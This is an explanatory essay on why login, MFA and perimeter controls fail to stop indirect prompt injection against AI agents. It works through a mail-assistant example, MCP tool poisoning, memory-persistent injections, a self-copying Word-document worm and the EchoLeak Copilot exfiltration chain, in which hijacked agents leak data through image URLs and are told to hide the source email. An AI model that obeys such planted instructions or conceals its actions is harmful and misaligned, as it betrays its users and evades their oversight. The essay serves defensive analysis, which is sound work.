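# How attackers get past login and perimeter controls around AI agents, and why vendor defences lag

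## What an AI agent can reach, and what logins and perimeters check

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools to read data and take actions for a user or an organisation. A tool is a function, such as one that reads mail, fetches a web page or runs code. The software around the model sends it the user's request, runs the tool the model calls and returns the result. The model then calls another tool or gives its final answer. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an agent may fetch tools and data for its model many times in one task. Each fetch adds text to what the model works from, and much of it comes from people the user has never met.

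Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, by the project's own count (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Attackers also run their own agents as hacking tools, but the concern here is outsiders using someone else's agent to break in.

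### Two kinds of authority

An agent needs permission in other systems to do useful work, and it usually holds that permission in one of two ways. Microsoft describes both in its documentation for Graph, the programming interface to its mail, files and calendars. In delegated access, the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user who has given it a standing permission to act in another service. This permission is called an OAuth grant, after the common standard for it. The application uses the grant through tokens, which are digital passes that a login service issues after login. A token gives access to whoever presents it, unless the service has bound it to a device.

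In app-only access, the agent has its own identity, often called a service account, and no person signs in. The application logs in with its own ID and secret, much as a person would with a username and password.

Delegated access and app-only access have very different limits. An application with delegated access can never reach more than its user can. In Microsoft's example, an application has permission to read all files on behalf of a user named Tom, but it can read only the files that Tom can already open. Those can still be numerous, since they include files he owns, files that colleagues shared with him and files he can open because he belongs to a team. Few people could list the last group from memory. App-only access is not limited by any user's permissions. According to Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access*, an application with a given role has "fully unconstrained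 access" to whatever that role governs.

Delegated access looks like the safer choice for an assistant that serves one person. But Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* calls it a poor fit for work that must run without a signed-in user, such as automation. An assistant that handles one person's mail overnight serves a single user but has to run without her signed in.

### A mail assistant, from login to the middle of the night

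Suppose an employee connects a mail assistant to her work account so that it can sort her messages and answer routine ones. The assistant's website sends her browser to her employer's login service, where she types her password and confirms the login on her phone. This completes authentication, the check of who is asking. It is called multifactor authentication (MFA) because it requires two or more kinds of proof.

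A consent screen then lists the scopes, the named permissions the assistant requests, which here are to read mail and send mail. She clicks Allow. This step begins authorisation, which means deciding what an identified party may do. The login service issues the assistant an access token, which typically lasts about an hour, and usually a second token that lets the assistant get new access tokens for weeks without asking her again.

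Three weeks after the user logs in, a message arrives. The assistant presents its token, and the mail server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers reading mail, then hands over the message. The model reads it, writes a reply and calls the sending tool, and the server runs the same check for permission to send. The user gets no MFA prompt because nobody is logging in. MFA worked as intended at the original login, but it doesn't check what the model has read since.

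NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, points out that a server checks an ordinary token but not who is presenting it. A thief who copies the token can therefore use it from elsewhere. In the mail assistant's case, the assistant is the rightful holder, but the token leaves out the employee's purpose. She clicked Allow so that the assistant would sort her mail and answer routine questions, while the token records only that it may read and send mail.

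Standards bodies have not settled this. Booth and colleagues asked industry, among other questions, how to establish least privilege (giving an identity only the access its present task needs) for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The comment period closed on 2 April 2026, but the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still lists the project as soliciting comments on its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

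Employees also connect personal agents to work systems without going through a consent screen, according to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026). Some agents sign in through their own browser with a password the employee has saved there, so the login looks to the application like the employee's own. Others use long-lived API keys, fixed strings that give any program that sends them access to a service. The article has a commercial slant, but NIST, drawing on public comments on the concept paper, describes the same habits and adds that people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

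An agent that runs on an employee's laptop may need no access grant at all. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the documentation and source code of five widely used agents, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Nearly all of them can read and write files, run shell commands, fetch from the network and keep a memory between sessions, and by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. In the paper's experiments on the three coding agents, a file write that the agent's file tool refused went through when the agent used the shell, because only the file tool checked for it. Unlike the shell result, the paper's broader claim that agents lack 65 of 116 textbook operating-system protections and functions depends on how one matches an agent's parts to an operating system's. All five products do offer some sandbox around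 the whole agent.

### What each control checks

A perimeter control checks what may enter or leave a system at its edge. Examples are firewalls, mail filters and domain allow-lists, which block every destination not listed. Together with MFA, these controls make up most of what separates an ordinary organisation's mail from the outside world. Five of them apply to the mail assistant as follows.

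| Control | What it checks | When | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | That the person logging in has a second proof, such as a phone | At login, and when the login service asks for a fresh one | What the agent does afterwards with the tokens from that login |
| Firewall | Where a connection comes from, where it goes and of what type it is | When traffic crosses the network's edge | The reason for a call on a connection it permits |
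| Email sender authentication (SPF, DKIM, DMARC) | That the domain in the sender's address vouches for the message | When the message arrives | What the text asks its reader to do |
| Browser content policy | From which domains a page may load images, scripts and the like | When the browser displays the page, including an agent's reply | Data tucked into a request to a permitted domain, and requests that bypass the browser |
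| Data-loss monitoring | Patterns such as card numbers or marked documents in outgoing data | When data leaves by a monitored route | Data that the agent has reworded, encoded or split up |

On the first row, Persona (2026) argues that an agent can satisfy all three classic authentication factors through legitimate delegation, and that the person who delegated may then be unable to see what the agent does. Persona sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

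Firms increasingly want agents to get past their firewalls. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announces tunnels, still a research preview, that connect its Claude models to tools inside a company's private network without inbound firewall rules or a public address. This has a security benefit, since a tool with no public address is harder for strangers to attack directly. But a firewall that checks incoming connections has little to act on when the agent makes the call.

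Sender authentication is designed to stop impersonation and does so fairly well, but an attacker who writes from his own properly configured domain is impersonating nobody and passes. The developer Simon Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that anyone can email an agent that reads email and tell it what to do. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, and the message's headers contain no sign of it.

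An attack on Salesforce's agent illustrates the row on browser policies. Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in a web form that feeds sales enquiries into Salesforce, and the agent followed them when an employee later asked it a question. Its reply contained an image whose web address carried customer data. Salesforce's policy restricted the domains from which images could load, but according to Willison, the list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. The researchers registered it, so the browser complied with the policy when it sent the data to their server, where it appeared in the logs.

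In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) got secrets past a simple data-loss monitor by having an agent split them across several requests. However, they used a small model on a local test bed and gave it the secrets directly.

None of these controls tests the purpose of an action by an authorised identity. When the mail assistant forwards a contract at two in the morning, the token is valid, the firewall permits the connection, and the action falls within what the employee allowed, but none of this establishes whether she wanted the contract sent. The log will show her assistant sending mail as usual. Six national agencies, including CISA (2026) in the United States, list "accountability gaps" among the risks in their joint guidance on agents. The trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech reports that the guidance describes hijacked agents that approve payments or leak data while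 looking legitimate in audit logs.

Better identity checks narrow the gap but don't close it. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires an agent's software to verify which login service issued a code before redeeming it, and it puts the name of the tool in a header where a gateway can check it. The gateway can then identify a call to the mail-sending tool, but not the reason for the call. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute recommend that an agent be unable to pull any record its user could not pull through the normal application. That is sound advice, but it would not prevent access to the two-in-the-morning contract, because the employee can open that contract.

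Logins and firewalls never checked an employee's purpose either, so this problem is not new. Organisations have always relied on employees' own judgement to fill the gap, and most people will not forward a contract because a stranger's email tells them to. Some do, which is why phishing works. An agent is given the employee's access, but it is unclear whether it has comparable judgement about whom to obey.

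### The confused deputy

Computer security has called this failure the "confused deputy" since the 1980s. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a system directory. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write in that directory so it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one day a user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing data.

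The user was allowed to run the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write in the directory, so the incident involved no stolen password or faulty check. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because a less privileged party induces it to.

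Hardy's account of the failed repairs has aged best. Making the compiler reject file names in the system directory would have blocked legitimate requests. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever somebody added one. The engineers did let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both names a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and can only do so for a file he has the right to write to himself.

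The mail assistant is in the compiler's position because it uses the employee's authority while processing a stranger's text. TechInformed notes that the six agencies' guidance includes a confused-deputy scenario for agents. Tymshare's compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate operations, so a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each. The agent's case is harder in this respect, because the employee's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one run of text, and Willison argues that models cannot reliably rank instructions by their source. In Lan and colleagues' slightly different account of the confusion, the agent is unsure what its user meant, whereas Hardy's compiler mixed up whom it was working for. Either way, a fix like Hardy's has to go in the software around the model, where code can still tell the two sources apart.

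### Three risky conditions

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs more than the ability to confuse it. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker exfiltrate data, meaning move it to a party not entitled to it: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He calls the combination the lethal trifecta. External communication includes any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the user might click.

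The mail assistant needs only a mailbox to meet all three conditions, because the contents are private, anyone who knows the address can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved the same three conditions. In another of Willison's examples, an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub let an agent read private code and public issues, which any stranger can file. The agent could also open pull requests (proposed code changes), which could expose the private code.

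More often, the conditions come together because a user combines tools from different makers, each reasonable alone. An employee who adds a web-search tool to an assistant that already reads company files may create all the conditions without either vendor making a mistake. Willison thinks that vendors cannot protect people who mix tools like this, and that users must avoid the combination themselves. This is a lot to ask of someone who only wants help with email, particularly as MCP exists to make such mixing easy.

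The AWS and SANS specialists warn against the same three capabilities and advise against giving any one component all of them. A mail assistant is much less useful if it cannot read mail from strangers, cannot see old correspondence, or cannot send mail. Willison thinks outbound communication is generally the easiest of the three to restrict, since an agent can lose most of its outward channels and stay useful.

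His conditions are about data theft, but an attacker may want something else. If an agent has the authority to approve and pay invoices, an attacker can do harm by sending it a convincing fake one, even if the agent has no way to send data out.

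## How injected instructions take over an agent's task

To misuse an agent's access, an attacker first has to get the agent's model to read his text. In direct prompt injection, he types it into the agent's input himself. In indirect prompt injection, he leaves it in something the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page, so he never needs an account on any system the agent uses. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They treated the hijacked agent as a confused deputy, as Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojan Hippo Bench*.

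### From a request to the wrong tool call

Suppose the employee with the mail assistant asks it to summarise today's unread messages and draft a reply to each. The model calls the mail-reading tool and gets the messages, including one from the attacker. Below an ordinary greeting, the attacker's message contains an instruction for the assistant to forward a file to an outside address. The software adds all the messages to the text the model has received so far and sends everything back to the model.

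The model should now write a summary, but if the attack works, it calls the forwarding tool instead. The software runs that call with the employee's token, which allows sending mail, so the mail server accepts it. The model may then finish the summary, so the employee gets what she asked for and has no reason to look further.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put these steps into symbols in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents. Before step t, the model's context is Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁). T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's past actions, and the O's are observations, the results its tools returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of Hₜ. The attacker can't alter T, the model or the software around it, but can alter one of the O's, and that can be enough to change the next action. The context keeps both the planted passage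 and the action it caused, so they can influence every later step.

He and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker doesn't know the user's task and can't watch the agent work. The attacker therefore has to write text that will succeed whatever the agent is doing, which is harder than my example makes it look, but can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost.

### Why the model follows the wrong text

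The software marks the source of each piece of text with a tag that names a role: system (the operator's standing instructions), user, tool, the model's own reasoning, or its answers. Developers train chat models to give system text priority over user text and to treat tool output only as information. But the tags arrive in the same stream as the text they label, and how reliably a model follows them depends on its training.

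In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. Ordinary conversations can't show this, because a user's messages carry user tags and also sound like a user, and either could explain the role the model assigns. So they wrapped each of a set of plain web text passages in the tags of all five roles in turn. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations, to predict which tags surrounded the passage. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For any new text, the probe gives the probability that the model represents it as the user's words, as tool output and so on.

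The researchers ran the probes on 200 real conversations in four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which is how an injected command reaches an agent. If the tags determined which role the models perceived, the probability of "user" would have fallen to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never passed 20%, so in these models the way a text sounds outweighs the label that records its source.

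The probe's ratings, taken before the model had written anything, also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarised web pages containing the same request to leak a file, introduced in 212 different ways. The agent leaked the file in 2% of the trials where the probe rated the request least like the user's words, and in 70% of those where it rated the request most like them. An introduction could work for some other reason and raise the rating as a side effect, but higher ratings also went with more leaks among introductions that made the same claim about who was speaking.

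Text that imitates the model's own reasoning was more effective still. In a separate test, an agent with access to a file of secrets summarised a web page that contained an ordinary fake user request. All but one of the models ignored the request at least 98% of the time; the exception, gpt-oss-20b, leaked the file in 26% of trials. Adding forged reasoning in the model's style raised the attack's success rate to between 56% and 70%. In a chat test, rewording the forgery to keep its argument but lose its style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument seems to have mattered little.

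The attack results come from six OpenAI models released in 2025, and the probe results from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Larger or newer models may distinguish between roles better. The probe also relies on the simplifying assumption that each role corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, although its success in predicting attacks suggests it measures something real.

The models may be unable to tell sources apart, yet they reliably ignored the ordinary fake request. Ye and colleagues explain this by saying that models have memorised what common attacks look like. A model that refuses to upload a secrets file because the request resembles an attack hasn't worked out who is asking, so it may miss an unfamiliar attack and may also refuse when the real user asks for an upload. I find this persuasive for the models they tested, but it is inferred from the probes and other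 people's red-teaming, and nobody has shown that training couldn't teach a model to identify sources properly.

Ye and colleagues found that the internal signal for system text fades the further into the context a passage appears, and that adding more system tags doesn't restore it. A system-text rule against obeying emails may therefore carry less authority than the operator expects if it comes at the end of a long set of standing instructions.

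### New tool calls and altered ones

He et al. divide hijacks by whether the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. A control-flow attack needs such a tool, as when a user asks an agent to summarise her mail and planted text makes the agent send money. In a data-flow attack, the agent makes a call it would have made anyway, but the attacker changes the call's inputs. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise something and publish the summary, and the agent publishes the attacker's text.

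Software can stop many control-flow attacks without understanding the text. If a summary needs only the mail-reading tool, the software can withhold the others while the agent writes it. This doesn't work for data-flow attacks, because the task needs the same tool the attacker is using. If the employee asks her assistant to pay a supplier's invoice and a planted passage changes the account number, the log shows a payment, as it would have without the attack.

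Checking the contents of the call is difficult too, since the correct account number also came from an email. Outside content has to be able to influence what an agent does, or there would be no point in reading it. He and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language may properly determine whether the agent emails Alice or Bob. If the agent emails Carol because of something on the page, the page has had more influence than the user allowed.

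Some users give instructions that let an attacker set the agent's task. If someone asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item. He et al. exclude such cases from what their defence tries to prevent, which is fair, because the agent is doing what its user told it to do. I suspect people often give such instructions, though, and "deal with my inbox" comes close.

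They also leave out attacks that change only what the agent tells its user. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*. A seller plants general instructions, for any agent that reads them, in content it controls about its own product. The agent gains no tools or permissions, the facts about the products stay the same, and the seller learns nothing about the user. The agent itself tailors the message, by matching the product to what it knows of the user's needs and offering help with the next steps.

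With GPT-5 as the assistant, the planted instructions raised the share of cases where the user chose the seller's product by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Language models played the users, and real shoppers may be more or less suspicious. The product always met the user's core requirements, so the study measured steering among acceptable options rather than the sale of something useless. Access controls do not help against this attack, because the user authorises the purchase herself.

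### Mail, calendars and tool descriptions

Email is the easiest place to plant text. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that hidden instructions in outside emails could manipulate Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Outlook. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he made it change the times in a daily calendar summary, insert internal material into replies to the attacker, and falsely report a cyberattack on the organisation. He used a fabricated tool result to produce the false report, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that text can pass for something it isn't.

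Copilot was giving an outsider's text influence that only the user should have. *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, Microsoft's entry for the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, advises administrators to turn on tagging of external senders. The tags let Microsoft's software isolate untrusted mail before Copilot receives it. This means ordinary code distinguishes inside from outside mail, as it should, but the protection works only if an administrator turns tagging on. It also would not obviously help with a message from a colleague's hijacked account.

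The same email can also have different effects in different parts of one vendor's product. TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* describes tests in which Outlook's summarise feature sometimes detected suspicious instructions and refused to produce a summary. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to reproduce the attacker's text, which it added to an otherwise normal summary.

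Calendar invitations, like email, put a stranger's words in front of an assistant, which reads them when the user asks about her day. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Nassi and colleagues in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a target, take data and turn on a boiler.

Attackers can also plant instructions in tool descriptions, a less obvious place. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools with a plain-language description of each for the model. A user may see the description once, when she approves the tool, or not at all. The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025).

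A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how the attack could work against a legitimate tool. The user has connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to one the attacker controls. The attacker's server offers a tool that returns a fact of the day, and the user approves it. The next time the server starts, it sends a different description of the tool, which contains instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. When the user later asks the agent to send a message, the agent changes the recipient and adds the user's earlier chats, without ever calling the attacker's tool.

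None of the protections in place stopped the attack. WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones, but the agent works with the decrypted text. Isolating the attacker's server would make no difference, because the attack is in the description and not in the code. Cursor, the coding agent Invariant Labs used for the test, asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar number and only the harmless beginning of the text. In *Jumping the line* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits compares the general problem to an alarm that switches on after the burglars are inside, because a server can influence the model as soon as the agent connects, while many checks wait for a tool call.

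The user approved the tool's original description, but the agent's software accepted whatever the server sent later. The attack would have failed if the software had stored the approved description and asked for approval again when it changed. This check would not stop a server whose description was hostile from the start, unless the user read it closely.

Invariant Labs also made the agent leak a user's contacts without a hostile server, by sending her an ordinary WhatsApp message. The researchers had to adapt the text to the format in which the agent received messages. They suspected that models give tool output less weight than tool descriptions, either because of their training or because descriptions are more prominent in the context. Invariant Labs sells security products for agents. Its tests date from spring 2025, so the exact attacks may no longer work.

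### Instructions that wait in memory

In all of these attacks, the agent either reads the planted text in the same session in which it does the damage or loads it again from the attacker's server. Long-term memory removes this requirement. Many assistants now save information from one session and load it into later ones, so an attacker who gets an instruction saved needs the agent to read his email only once.

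Das and colleagues call their version Trojan Hippo. A user asks her assistant to read her mail, and a planted email leads it to store an instruction in its memory, with no visible sign. Weeks later, she mentions her income while asking for help with her tax return, and the assistant emails her message to the attacker. The researchers tested this on a simulated email assistant with synthetic data. An automated search wrote the attack emails, trying eight variants a round for up to 40 rounds, and the researchers then ran the best ones on test cases the search had not seen. The table gives the success rates when 100 harmless sessions separate the email from the sensitive conversation.

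| Type of memory | How it works | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with attacks written for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | The agent saves items to a list, which the software loads into every session | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts | A second model reduces each exchange to short facts, and the software retrieves the relevant ones | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable archive | The software stores past conversations in pieces and retrieves the closest matches | 85% | 80% | 70% |
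| Sliding window | The software keeps the full history until the context is full, then drops the oldest part | 100% | 60% | 35% |

Differences between neighbouring cells mean little. Each figure for the first two models comes from only 60 runs, and attack success varied widely when the authors shuffled the order of the harmless sessions, with a standard deviation of 43% for the archive and 33% for the sliding window. The GPT-5 figures probably understate the danger, because the authors didn't tune attacks against that model, which would have cost too much. The finding that success didn't fade as harmless sessions accumulated does hold up.

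Memory also gives the attacker's words more weight. An email arrives labelled as tool output, which models learn to treat with some suspicion. Once the agent has saved a passage from it, the software loads that passage into the system text of later sessions, which models are trained to give the most authority. With some kinds of memory, the user can't inspect what the agent has stored.

Besides email, attackers can use links and web pages to inject instructions. Microsoft warns that a link can open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, so that one click delivers instructions to its memory, and says most major assistants support such links. Måløy found that a malicious web page caused Copilot's summarise feature to save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the user's web and work sessions until somebody deleted it. Microsoft has since fixed this for all its customers, according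 to iTnews.

Das and colleagues tried four defences. Storing only the user's own messages cut attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro to between 5% and 10%, but the assistant forgot its own earlier advice. With the searchable archive, its recall of that advice fell from 95% to 25%. Saving nothing from sessions in which the agent had read mail cut attack success to 5% or less, but the agent could never remember anything from an email. The weakest defence, an 80-character limit on each stored item, made no difference with the explicit list.

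The fourth defence labels anything derived from untrusted sources and blocks sending in any session that has touched labelled material. No attack got through, and the authors prove that this two-session attack can't succeed, provided the software never loses track of a label. But under this rule the assistant can't answer an email it has just read unless the user steps in, which for many people would defeat the purpose of having a mail assistant.

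### Instructions that copy themselves

Måløy hid instructions in a Word document as tiny white text on a white background, which a reader wouldn't see. Copilot in Word removes formatting before the model receives the text, so the model gets the hidden passage along with everything else. When someone used the document as source material for a report, Copilot halved the report's financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the new file. That file could then do the same to the next report, even after the original document was gone.

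Copilot can find the infected file on its own while searching the victim's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) gives the example of a market analysis downloaded from the internet that corrupts a company's financial report. Willison (2026) writes that he had often seen hidden white text, but never any designed to copy itself. Måløy's demonstration is a proof of concept, and he has withheld the exact wording.

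In He and colleagues' terms, this is a data-flow attack. The user asked Copilot to write a document and it wrote one, using only the access it needed. No data leaves the organisation and no outside server takes part, so a firewall or data-loss monitor has nothing to detect. Employees spread the infection by reusing each other's files, as they always have.

Microsoft changed the product and later the underlying model, but a reworded attack got through both times. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that the attack still worked 144 days after Måløy's first warning. He thinks the flaw is hard to close because the model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced it. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on the AI security blog Embrace The Red, reaches a similar view of prompt injection in general and recommends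 limiting what an agent can do. That is harder with a writing assistant than with a mail assistant, because a writing assistant must be able to write in the document.

Måløy advises Microsoft's customers to treat every document from outside as untrusted and to review whatever Copilot has touched before sending it on. The review is more useful, because after one round of copying the infected file is a colleague's report, and most people would have no reason to treat it as coming from outside.

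## How data leaves through channels the agent is allowed to use

Måløy's worm corrupted documents without sending them outside the organisation. An attacker who wants to steal data has to get it out, and most assistants provide several ways to do so because users want them to show pictures, offer links and fetch web pages. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists the routes that Rehberger and others had demonstrated in commercial products by then.

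Images, the route used in the Salesforce attack, were among the most common channels. When a model's reply includes an image, the user's browser requests it from the address the model wrote. An injected instruction can therefore make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data. The server logs the address even if the image doesn't exist. Rehberger found this flaw in Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot Chat and several Google products, among others.

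A clickable link leaks data in the same way once the user clicks it. Chat programs such as Slack and Teams automatically fetch linked pages to show previews, so no click is needed there. An agent with tools may expose data without sending it anywhere. In one demonstration, instructions on a web page made ChatGPT use a plugin to change a user's private code repositories to public, so anyone could have downloaded them.

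OpenAI responded to the image problem by adding a check on image addresses to ChatGPT, but its mobile apps and the Mac app it released in 2024 lacked the check. Rehberger showed that an attacker could exploit such a gap by planting one instruction in ChatGPT's memory that sent the attacker every later conversation.

### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions from her mailbox, files and Teams chats, and from her organisation's internal sites. For each question, it searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model receives. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger's email could cause this search to leak data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

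The attacker sends the employee an email, which she doesn't have to open. Later, she asks Copilot about something else, and its search returns part of the email along with her own files. The researchers made the email long and covered many workplace subjects, so that parts of it would match many different questions. The model follows the instructions in the email, picks out the most sensitive information it has received and writes it into the address of an image in its reply. When her browser requests the image, it sends the data to the attacker. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee does nothing except use Copilot as usual.

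Only employees can log in to Copilot, but the attacker didn't need to. After his email reached the mailbox, he still had to get past a classifier, a filter that removed links, the need for somebody to click, and the browser's content policy.

Microsoft ran the classifier on incoming content to stop injected instructions from reaching the model. It could work only if such instructions looked different from ordinary business mail, which is full of instructions to people. The researchers wrote theirs as a request to the employee, without mentioning an AI or an assistant. Such an email is hard to detect because the same words would be harmless, if odd, in a message that only a person read. Ravia adds that good collections of real injection attempts are scarce, which makes a classifier hard to train. He thinks detection is difficult but not impossible.

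The link filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies before the employee saw them, so it had to recognise every link. Copilot formats its replies in Markdown, a simple markup language with more than one way to write a link. The filter caught the usual form but missed another, which the page then displayed as a normal link. This is an ordinary programming error, in which the code that checks a text and the code that displays it interpret the text differently. Unlike the classifier's mistake, it has a standard fix, which is to make both interpret the text the same way.

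At this point the researchers could steal data only if the employee clicked a link. A researcher had reported a similar attack the year before, in February 2024, in which a phishing email could make Copilot search a user's inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Because a wary employee might not click a link she hadn't asked for, the Aim researchers used an image instead, written in the form that the filter missed. The browser tried to fetch it as soon as the reply appeared.

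The browser then blocked the request to the researchers' server, because the content policy on Copilot's page allowed images from just over two dozen domains, nearly all of them Microsoft's. However, some Microsoft services fetch material from other sites on request, so data sent to an allowed domain could still leave Microsoft. The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the address.

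Microsoft's list had no lapsed domain, unlike Salesforce's, so keeping it up to date would not have helped. An administrator would have had to know what every service at every listed domain could be made to fetch.

Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have led the employee back to the email. The researchers got around this by including an instruction not to mention the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) conclude in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken image.

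Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation made the model use internal data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a high-privilege one to open files for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy. His company sells a product that looks for such violations, but the comparison doesn't depend on the product.

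### Correct verdicts from the other controls

The classifier and the link filter made wrong decisions, but the ordinary login and perimeter controls could all have worked correctly while the data left.

| Control | Question it answers | Verdict | Why the verdict is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and MFA | Is this the employee? | Yes | She signed in herself, and the attacker never tried to |
| File permissions | May she read this material? | Yes | Copilot retrieves only what she can open |
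| Email sender authentication | Does the sender's domain vouch for the message? | Yes | The attacker can write from a domain he owns |
| Spam and malware filter | Does the message carry a known threat? | No | It is plain text that reads like business mail |
| Browser content policy | Is the image from an approved domain? | Yes | The browser requests it from Teams |
| Company firewall | Is the connection permitted? | Yes | Employees use Teams all day |
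| Data-loss monitor | Does outgoing data match a known pattern? | Probably not | The model can choose any text, and it travels in a request to a Microsoft service |

The entries for the mail controls, the firewall and the data-loss monitor describe their normal behaviour, because the researchers attacked Copilot and not a particular company's network. Some companies have stricter settings, but Ravia writes that, to his knowledge, no setting an administrator could change would have prevented the attack. A company could have blocked the Teams service at its firewall, but few would have had reason to before they heard of EchoLeak.

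### Five months to a fix, and two severity scores

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, new problems appeared in May, and Aim delayed publication until Microsoft had resolved them. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. On 11 June, Aim published its findings and Microsoft published an entry for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

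Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a public database that carries both records, shows that both rate the attack as easy to carry out over a network, with no account or user action needed, and the loss of confidentiality as high. Only Microsoft recorded a small effect on data integrity and a change of scope, which means the flaw can harm something beyond the vulnerable component.

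Under the scoring formula, the change of scope alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the integrity rating brings it to 9.3. The main disagreement is therefore whether Copilot is a separate component from the mailbox and files it can access. If it is, the email crossed a boundary between components, whereas if they are all one product, it harmed only the component that had the flaw. Microsoft treated them as separate, which is the more severe reading and fits what happened, since the information the attacker wanted came from the mailbox and the files.

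Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. It told Fortune (2025) that Aim's report had allowed it to act "before our customers were impacted". Aim knew of no victims either, and CISA's assessment, which GCVE also carries, lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft is better placed to know than its customers, because their own records would show at most a routine request to Teams, and the onward request to the attacker came from a Microsoft service.

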